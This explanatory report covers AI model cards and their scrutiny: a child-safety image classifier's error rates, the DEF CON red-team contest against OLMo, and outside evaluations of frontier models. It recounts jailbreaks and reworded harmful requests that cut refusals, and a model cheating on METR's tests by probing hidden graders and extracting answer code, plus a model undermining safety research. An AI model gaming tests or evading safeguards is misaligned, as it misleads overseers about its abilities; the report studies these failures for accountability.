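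*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of "AI" labels on images, found that participants' acceptance of the labels depended on whether they trusted the social media platform and the labelling method, and that this trust was fragile when labels were wrong. The researchers conclude that the explanation of how a label works needs as much care as the label itself. For a model label, that explanation would have to cover who ran the tests and who checked them, which is hard to fit in a small box.

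### Health care

In December 2023, the US health department finalized a rule, HTI-1, requiring companies that sell certified health-record software to give hospitals something close to a model card. From January 2025, these companies had to let users see the "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, such as a tool's intended use, training data and test performance. In December 2025, the department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider deregulation. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has published its own model card for health tools, but using it is voluntary.

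HTI-1 gave people access to source attributes, but that is not evidence that they used them. Counting how many clinicians read the attributes would understate their value, because clinicians can benefit without reading them. A nurse who gets an alert that a patient may have sepsis has no time to study where the tool's training data came from, but the hospital committee that buys the tool does. If the developer tested it only on adults, the committee can keep it out of the children's ward. It would be more informative to compare the tools that hospitals bought, or the wards where they used them, before and after January 2025.

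Liang and colleagues found disclaimers on Hugging Face that a medical model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool." A doctor who uses an app built on such a model may never see the model's card, so the warning helps only if the app's developer acts on it or repeats it.

### A card for a child-safety classifier

Safety teams at online platforms are a more promising audience because they need a tool's error rates to set it up. OpenAI (2026) published such figures on 16 November in a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The classifier is meant to find new images, which have no fingerprint on file. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and test the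 classifier. OpenAI offers it free to organizations it has vetted.

ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, calls this the first model card for a classifier of its kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It blames the long wait on a "tragedy of first movers": testing is difficult, the law restricts who may handle the images, and nobody wants to publish first. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* adds an economic reason. Developers of general-purpose models compete for users, who can pass over a model without good documentation. Few companies sell child-safety classifiers, so their customers have had little power to demand documentation. This fits disclosure theory, in which a seller who withholds information loses money only if buyers can go elsewhere.

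Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Per 1,000 abuse images in each group, it would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and 97 to 155 of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected. OpenAI also discloses that results were weaker for the youngest children and that it has not tested the classifier on video.

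Rodriguez and colleagues say that platforms can use such figures to decide where to set the detection threshold and when to involve human reviewers. The classifier gives each image a risk score, and the platform flags images that reach the threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. Kumari writes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that reviewers can also use the scores to decide which images to examine first.

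To plan for this work, a platform must know how many flags will be correct, and that depends heavily on how common abuse images are. Let *p* be the share of images that show abuse, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent images that it flags by mistake. The proportion of correct flags, which engineers call precision, is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

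The figures in this example are invented. At the lower threshold, the classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1 innocent image in 1,000. At the higher threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000.

| Images checked | Abuse images among them | Threshold | Abuse images caught | Innocent images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary uploads | 100 | Lower | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
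| 1,000,000 ordinary uploads | 100 | Higher | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 10,000 images that users reported | 1,000 | Lower | 900 | 9 | 99% |

At the same threshold, 8% of the images a classifier flags among ordinary uploads are abuse images, compared with 99% among images that users have already reported. A developer who tested it on a collection with many abuse images could truthfully publish the 99%, and a platform that expected the same from ordinary uploads would hire far too few reviewers. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of images to review from 1,090 to 180, but the platform would miss ten more abuse images and has to decide whether that is acceptable. ROOST praises OpenAI for explaining in the card why precision on test images can differ from precision on real traffic.

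OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to show abuse (100/52 ≈ 1.9). But this could mean a rise from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%, and a platform would need a very different number of reviewers in each case.

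Results from OpenAI's early partners are even harder to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on both the classifier and the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, but this figure does not measure false flags. A platform would do better to run the tool on a sample of its own traffic and have reviewers check the results.

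The platform can't tell from the card whether a rival's classifier treats Black children better, because the rivals haven't published cards. A careless buyer might prefer a company that publishes nothing to one that admits to catching only 61.3%. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other classifiers probably have similar biases, given past research on image filters and text moderation. They want OpenAI to investigate the gap and show improvement.

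These reviewers are well informed but not independent of the project. OpenAI launched the classifier with a connection to ROOST's software, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works with ROOST. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model-card proposal. Their article explains convincingly how a platform could use the figures. It appeared only eight days after the card, too early to show whether the card had led platforms to change their thresholds or hire more reviewers.

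### What short labels and long reports offer

Readers need different amounts of detail because they make different decisions.

| Reader | Decision | What a short label can offer | What takes a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using an app | Whether to rely on it for a task | Intended use and the most serious known failure | Little that is worth the reading time |
| Developer | Which model to build on | A quick comparison, if every label uses the same tests | Results by group, test settings |
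| Platform safety team | Threshold and number of reviewers | A reason to look further | Error rates at several thresholds, kinds of image tested |
| Hospital committee | Whether to buy a tool, and for which wards | A warning that the tool suits only certain patients | Who was in the test data and how results varied |
| Policymaker | What to regulate | The main abilities and risks in plain language | The evidence behind a company's claims |
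| Outside tester | Which claims to challenge | A few broad claims | Exact claims and enough of the method to repeat the test |

Neither format suits policymakers well. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposes a separate card for them in plain language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write a common standard, government bodies would adapt it to their needs, and companies would choose whether to take part. Plain language would help an official who has to vote on a bill without knowing what a false discovery rate is. But a company could also use its voluntary card to lobby on a bill that would regulate it, so the official's staff would still need the full report to check the card.

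Whoever designs a label must also decide which facts matter most. A single detection rate for OpenAI's classifier would hide the much lower rate for images tagged as Black, just as an average would hide the smile detector's errors on older men. One more line on the label would be enough to show the lowest figure for any group.

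## A public contest to disprove a model card

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, competed for cash by trying to show that a model card was wrong. AI Village, a volunteer group, organised the contest and called it Generative Red Team 2. Its target was OLMo, an open-weight language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), running with WildGuard, a filter that Ai2 built to catch harmful requests and answers. Over two days the participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). A later DEF CON almanac lists $7,850 in payments to 48 winners, about one participant in ten.

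### Flaws and vulnerabilities in practice

AI Village had run a simpler contest a year earlier. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers. They looked for single examples of bad behavior, and the organisers later conceded that this had uncovered no unknown flaws. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss any one bad answer because nobody expects a language model to be right every time.

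In 2024 the organisers therefore asked for flaws instead of vulnerabilities, a distinction that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had drawn in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). In one of their examples, a single junk email that gets past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, but an easy, repeatable way to get past it is worth reporting.

Language models produce too many answers for developers to handle failures one at a time. McGregor, Anoke and Judd point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (2024) that a model could correctly refuse 99% of the prompts that call for toxic content and still produce billions of toxic answers. If every prompt that produced one counted as a vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose billions, even if they all had the same cause.

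But a model can have flaws in this sense only if its developer states what it is for. Mitchell's template had included intended uses since 2018, yet McGregor, Anoke and Judd complained that the cards for language models listed properties and scores but not intended uses. Ai2 and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, therefore wrote a new card for the contest, in which they presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a way to block harmful ones.

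The organisers deliberately made these claims easy to attack. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues call them "unachievable", and the card also lacked some statements the organisers thought it should have. The number of successful reports therefore doesn't measure how well an ordinary card would hold up, particularly one already reviewed by a company's lawyers.

AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* offered a bounty for any report that led to a change in the documentation. Participants could pick a risky use, such as planning scuba dives, and measure how often the model's advice was unsafe. They could look for people whom existing tests had missed, such as the Māori. Or they could break down an average score by group to find one for which the model did much worse, as Mitchell and colleagues had done with the smile detector.

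### How the reviewers judged reports

Reviewers from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes played the part of the company. They used the three criteria in AI Village's *Rubric*.

| Criterion | Question | Best mark for a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the behavior violate the model card? | Violation: the card or the model needs changing |
| Consistency | Does a published test already cover the case? | Unknown: no published test covers it |
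| Evidence | Did the participant collect suitable data, and does it support the argument? | Adequate and sound |

Participants could challenge a claim that a published test supported, but reviewers would then examine the participants' data more closely. The rubric's example is HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that Ai2 used as evidence for the card. HarmBench's cybercrime questions cover only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so someone who tested another kind of cybercrime would not be contradicting an earlier result.

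Each report was a small scientific argument, and the reviewers had a weekend to assess 200 of them. They fully reviewed only the reports that passed some quick checks, and returned most to the participants without a full review. The most common reason was that the participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

Halfway through the first day, AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that a report good enough to change the card would now earn $500, up from $50. A new $50 prize would go to a single prompt that made the model violate the card. The organisers meant the larger prize to justify the work of collecting data, and the smaller one to encourage newcomers who could find a bad answer but didn't yet know how to build a case from it.

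The reviewers reassessed all the reports they had received and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The $50 tier had made jailbreaks worth mass-producing. AI Village notes that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs only about 100 tries to find a failure. From the end of the first day, jailbreaks therefore earned a bounty only if they showed a general failure, for which the prize was $500.

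Dustin Farley, a security engineer who was fairly new to language models, won the most money. He recalls in his *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he went to the reviewers' table to ask what a model card was. They told him to quote the line he disputed and compare the failure rate it gave with the rate he had measured. He eventually showed that a simple change to the text of harmful requests made the model much less likely to refuse them. The reviewers added to the card that such changes could reduce refusals of malicious requests from the usual 90% to between 66% and 72%.

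Farley won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers also reward single examples, within limits, but make systematic violations of the card the main goal.

### From an invented law to a new disclaimer

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single report. Like most participants, he began by trying to get past the safeguards, and he earned a bounty for it. When the rules changed, he couldn't see how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, so he asked an organiser. He concluded that the point was "not to approach the model adversarially, but to approach the model card adversarially."

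Testers in such a contest look for overstated claims in the card, or for warnings that users need and the card lacks, and then collect the evidence for a correction. If they were attacking the model itself, they would look for an answer that it shouldn't give.

Shea-Blymyer noticed that the card advertised broad abilities but did not mention legal advice. He remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for legal research, so he first asked OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked well, but he had to read every answer closely to check that it was wrong.

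Shea-Blymyer then asked about laws that didn't exist. In one prompt he posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo gave a bill number and explained what the bill would do. Because he had made the bill up, any summary had to be false, so he could score the answers without knowing any Nevada law.

After finding eight prompts that worked, he sent in a report with the success rate of each. The reviewers replied that he was close to the larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. This was sensible, since eight prompts might share a quirk of wording that explained the failures. He wrote 12 more about other imaginary legal documents and resubmitted the report. The reviewers then added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice, which was not intended to replace that of a qualified professional.

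Everyone at the contest already knew that language models make things up. Shea-Blymyer attributes his prize to showing that this made OLMo unsuitable for a whole class of uses. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation, which the participants had not received. The report moved a known limit into the document where users would look for it, which is useful but a smaller achievement than discovering a new danger.

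### When failures disprove a claim

Shea-Blymyer quotes one of the card's statistical claims, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose a participant asks 20 such questions and the model answers four of them. The card allows a failure rate of up to 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5% and the failures were independent, the probability of *k* failures in *n* questions would be

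*C*(*n*, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. For 20 questions, this gives 35.8% for no failures, 37.7% for one, 18.9% for two and 6.0% for three. These add up to 98.4%, leaving about 1.6% for four or more. A true rate below 5% would make four failures even less likely, so the participant has good evidence against the claim.

| Result | Probability of at least this many failures if the true rate is 5% | The same if the true rate is 10% |
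|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 20 prompts | 7.5% | 32% |
| 4 failures in 20 prompts | 1.6% | 13% |
| 10 failures in 100 prompts | 2.8% | 55% |

Researchers commonly reject a claim if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the claim is true. By that standard, 10 failures in 100 are enough to reject the card's claim but 3 in 20 are not, even though 15% is three times the rate the card allows and 10% is only twice that rate.

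The last column shows why the reviewers kept asking for more prompts. If the model failed 10% of the time, twice the card's limit, a participant with 20 prompts would have only a 13% chance of seeing the four failures needed to disprove the card. With 100 prompts, the chance of seeing the ten needed would be 55%.

Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for using different ones. For his first large report, Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each. If the model's answers to a given prompt are much the same every time, those 500 answers contain little more information than 20 would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, they are worth about 38 independent answers by the standard formula, 500/(1 + 24 × 0.5). The reviewers asked him for more data, and he concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

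The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the questions the card covers. They usually aren't, because a bounty hunter chooses prompts that work. Suppose 90% of toxic questions use plain wording and 10% use misleading wording. If the model refuses 99% of the plain questions and 59% of the misleading ones, it refuses 95% overall. A participant who asked 100 misleading questions would expect 41 failures. The card's average would still be correct, even though 41 failures would be practically impossible in a fair sample of 100 questions.

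Such a result refutes the claim only if the card's stated scope covers the misleading questions on their own. It would disprove a card that promised 95% refusals for any wording. If the card reported 95% on a named benchmark, it would be true but incomplete, and the right correction would be to add a line. Ai2 made this kind of correction after Farley's report, keeping the 90% figure as the usual rate and adding a lower one for altered prompts.

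Sometimes a card's wording leaves it unclear whether a test result contradicts it. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the card should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. A tester could establish the 90% beyond reasonable doubt with enough prompts, but testing can't show whether "minority groups" in the card was meant to include left-handed people.

Participants can also mistake chance results for flaws. If a model fails on 5% of questions about every group, and a participant tries 20 groups with 20 prompts each, the chance that at least one group produces four or more failures is about 27%. Testing that group again with fresh prompts would usually reveal the mistake.

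The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that counted against them. This helped, but reviewers still found reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data.

The organizers also found a mistake in their own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the contest's software passed the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. Ai2 had expected the software to guarantee a refusal. The actual setup made the system easier to jailbreak, and the participants, most of whom were attacking the filter, didn't know about it. Some of the failures they found may therefore reflect how the two models were connected more than the filter itself. This is another reason to test and document the whole system, as Meta's researchers had proposed in 2022.

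### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

The contest was also a trial run for a permanent way to report flaws. Software security already relies on coordinated disclosure, and a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists known flaws. If a company refuses to accept a report, the researcher can publish it so that others can judge it.

Cattell and colleagues argue that this works less well for machine learning. Other engineers can often reproduce a software fault, but they may not be able to tell whether a report of political or racial bias rests on a fair sample. A submitter can choose misleading examples, and a company can reject a sound report by claiming to have better data that it won't show. Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, changes the process in four ways.

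In an extended model card, the developer states the system's purpose and, where possible, gives figures that outsiders can check. One sample claim, for a malware detector, is a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. This is stricter than claiming the same rates on average across all customers, because poor results for a single customer can disprove it. The card also lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, and nobody can report these as new flaws.

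A developer could avoid nearly all reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues say their process is a poor fit for the sparse card of Mistral's base model, which the company meant others to build on. They therefore propose a "common use" clause, under which a developer would have to accept reports about a task once enough people use its general-purpose model for it, even if the original card left that task out. They don't say how many people would be enough.

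The developer checks whether the submitted examples support the report, then decides whether the behavior violates the card. A submitter who disagrees can appeal to an outside panel. The panel can look at the developer's confidential data, so a company with a good reason to reject a report can show the panel why without making the data public.

**Automated verification.** Reports contain prompts and answers in a standard format, so software can confirm the problem. The software saves the reports and reruns their prompts on later versions of the model, because a fault can return after retraining.

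Generative Red Team 2 was the most thorough test of the extended card. Participants with no background in the subject learned to dispute specific lines in the card and got some of them changed. The reviewers also widened the card's coverage by adding the warning about professional advice.

The contest was a weaker test of adjudication. AI Village had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, and volunteers did speak up for participants at the reviewers' table, but the decisions that McGregor and colleagues describe came from the developer's own panel. Ai2 had also volunteered for the contest and wanted people to find fault with its card. A company that stood to lose customers might have argued much harder, which is when an independent panel matters most.

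The automated part of the contest went worst. Most successful participants used the website instead of the programming interface, and the automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than they resolved. McGregor and colleagues think the most valuable addition would be a way for people to label answers by hand as safe or unsafe. They also needed specialists, including legal experts, to judge some of the reports, which would be expensive for a company that receives thousands of them. Sven Cattell, who helped organise the contest, wrote beforehand in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the process was mostly untested and its drawbacks were still unclear.

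### Forbidden uses and permitted uses

OLMo's card had left open whether people could rely on the model for legal advice. A developer can settle such cases in advance with a rule about uses that the card doesn't mention.

If a developer lists only forbidden uses, every other use is acceptable. Scuba divers, for example, are free to plan a dive with the model until somebody shows that its plans are dangerous and the developer adds diving to the list. If the developer lists permitted uses instead, divers shouldn't rely on the model until the developer has evidence that its plans are safe. McGregor and colleagues observe that developers of language models mostly list forbidden uses, advertising a general-purpose model and ruling out uses that later prove unsafe. Safety engineers tend to list permitted uses, because they gather evidence that a system is safe for a particular job in a particular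 setting.

When a model card lists forbidden uses, outsiders have to discover many of the dangers after release, and some may do so by getting hurt. If it lists permitted uses instead, the developer has to test each one before endorsing it. But no developer can test everything that people do with a language model, and few would want to tell customers that a general-purpose product supports only a dozen tasks.

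A developer can also avoid criticism by listing very few permitted uses, much as OpenAI did with its disclaimer for GPT-2. The "common use" clause would partly fix this, because a developer couldn't ignore dangerous dive plans if thousands of divers were asking the model for plans.

McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably a combination. The UL researchers among them would start with the uses that are most common and most likely to cause serious harm, then extend both lists until they cover most of what people are likely to do.

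They also suggest that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should forbid that use and train the model to refuse it. The refusal matters as much as the line in the card, because a user who gets bad legal advice despite a disclaimer has only ignored a warning. If the developer instead states in the card that the model refuses to give legal advice, a tester can measure how often it refuses and hold the developer to the claim.

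### What changed after the contest

The card changed during the contest. McGregor and colleagues believe the new disclaimer makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who cited invented cases in court papers. They did not test this, and a lawyer using an app built on OLMo might never see the card.

They also predicted that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports, but did not measure any improvement. In November 2024, Ai2's page on Hugging Face still dated the WildGuard model to 3 July, a month before the contest. Ai2 has since released other models, including *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* and the Olmo 3 family. A new model can behave better for many reasons, such as better training data, so a lower failure rate alone wouldn't show that the reports had helped.

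Researchers could investigate this using the raw data that the organisers published, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, which contains the requests that participants sent to OLMo. They could run the prompts from the successful reports on the 2024 system and on a newer one, then do the same with equally difficult prompts of kinds that nobody had reported. If failures fell much further for the reported kinds, the reports probably contributed to the improvement.

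Publishing the data is risky because it includes working jailbreaks for a model that Ai2 can't recall. AI Village had promised to release everything immediately after the event. Researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT gave OpenAI 90 days before they published. McGregor and colleagues don't settle how much to disclose about a flaw, or when.

After the contest, Cattell was more critical of model cards than of the hackers. In DEF CON's almanac, he wrote that the public can't properly red-team a model because the documentation of what the model should do is too fragmented and the tests behind that documentation are inadequate. He still wanted to extend vulnerability reporting to AI, with model cards designed for the purpose. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) quotes his more modest aim for AI security, to make any break "expensive and short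 lived."

The organisers also realised they had trusted the tests behind OLMo's card too readily. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, which announced a sequel for DEF CON 2025, therefore offered bounties for errors and gaps in the tests themselves. In June 2026, the announcement was still the only thing AI Village's website listed for that contest.

Other public contests have been much larger, but they mainly pay people to break models. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan invited people to provoke 44 kinds of harmful behavior in 22 models that act as agents. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts, succeeded 62,000 times and won $171,800. About 3.4% of attempts worked, but a reader can't compare this with the refusal rate in a model's card, because the attackers chose their own prompts and could keep adjusting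 them.

That freedom to adjust is the main attraction for people who study attacks. NIST, the US standards institute, values such contests because real attackers adapt to each defence, while a fixed benchmark does not. In 2026, IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published the results of its second red-teaming challenge on Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. In October, Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 for new ways to jailbreak models from leading developers.

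## Outside evaluators' checks of frontier reports

Ai2 wrote its card for people to challenge and gave hundreds of them a weekend to do so. The closest scrutiny of frontier developers' reports comes from a few specialist organisations, whose checks take four forms.

| Check | Access needed | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Early use of the model, sometimes without its safeguards and with its reasoning visible | The evaluator's donors or a government; the developer often provides free use of the model | The developer can usually review the findings and may be able to block some |
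| Reviewing the developer's own evidence | Unpublished documents and answers from staff | Usually the evaluator's donors | Depends on the contract; some developers have had a veto |
| Reading the report closely | Published documents | The reader | The reader |
| Repeating a published test after release | The public model and the test, or a close copy | The tester, including the computing bill | The tester |

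Evaluators must sign an agreement to see a developer's confidential information, so developers tend to have the most control over what the public learns when evaluators have the deepest access.

### Testing before release

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

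GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it put code in its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

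| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose the model tries ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR drops the four attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the way METR counts those four attempts can change the estimate substantially.

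METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. The resulting score is less reliable as an upper limit on a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

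METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

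### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

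Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could lower the reported risk but was unlikely to raise it.

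One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and someone with only the public report could not have found the mistake.

Anthropic's argument also had a gap. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, a model might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. METR pointed out that this alone could greatly speed up AI progress and bring about the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

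METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR published its review in May, too late to affect the release.

Anthropic could redact sensitive passages from METR's review and, because the process was a pilot, veto the whole review. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing, and it wants future agreements to drop the veto. METR also wrote a second version without its objection to the miscount, because it expected Anthropic to correct the error.

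Developers still choose whether to have outside reviews. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the August edition but had not done so.

### Reading a card closely

Anyone can read a published card and look for gaps and contradictions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises one such reading by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. When Simula published it, outsiders could not rerun the tests because a US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone to comply.

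The team compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders could not have reproduced several of the strongest benchmark results even with access to the models. Those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service doesn't offer.

Simula also found unfavorable results beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found in pre-release tests that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test its own behavior. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling self-harm. Readers need the underlying rates to judge how serious a sevenfold increase is.

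The team also criticised a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Testers who repeat one of Anthropic's tests through the public service might therefore get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the company had exaggerated its results.

Simula also found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with rivals' models and about contamination, where test material has leaked into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

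Close reading takes few resources, and no developer can stop it. It works well for finding results that a company has played down, but a reader who has only the card cannot tell whether the company measured those results correctly.

### Why a repeated test can give another number

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover without instructions. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both sets of results on the same day.

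With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacted long conversations so that Astra could reuse its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
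|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, so a tester who tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

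Lost memory can have such a large effect because the risk of getting stuck compounds over a long game. Suppose a model gets stuck only when it loses its earlier reasoning, and the chance of this is 15% on each level. Its chance of finishing six levels is then 0.85⁶, or 38%. A harness that prevents the loss would raise this to 100% without improving the model's skill at any level.

OpenAI had already reported the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after retesting GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

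On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold improvement. Much of the news coverage in September instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness, which made the improvement look nearly thirteenfold. TNW admits that it made this mistake too.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same conditions. The adapter score is closer to what a customer can get with the features OpenAI designed for its model. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually more relevant, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whichever harness works best.

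Outsiders can also build their own harnesses. Strands Agents claims its harness reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's published 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it needs confirmation, but it fits the pattern in ARC Prize's results.

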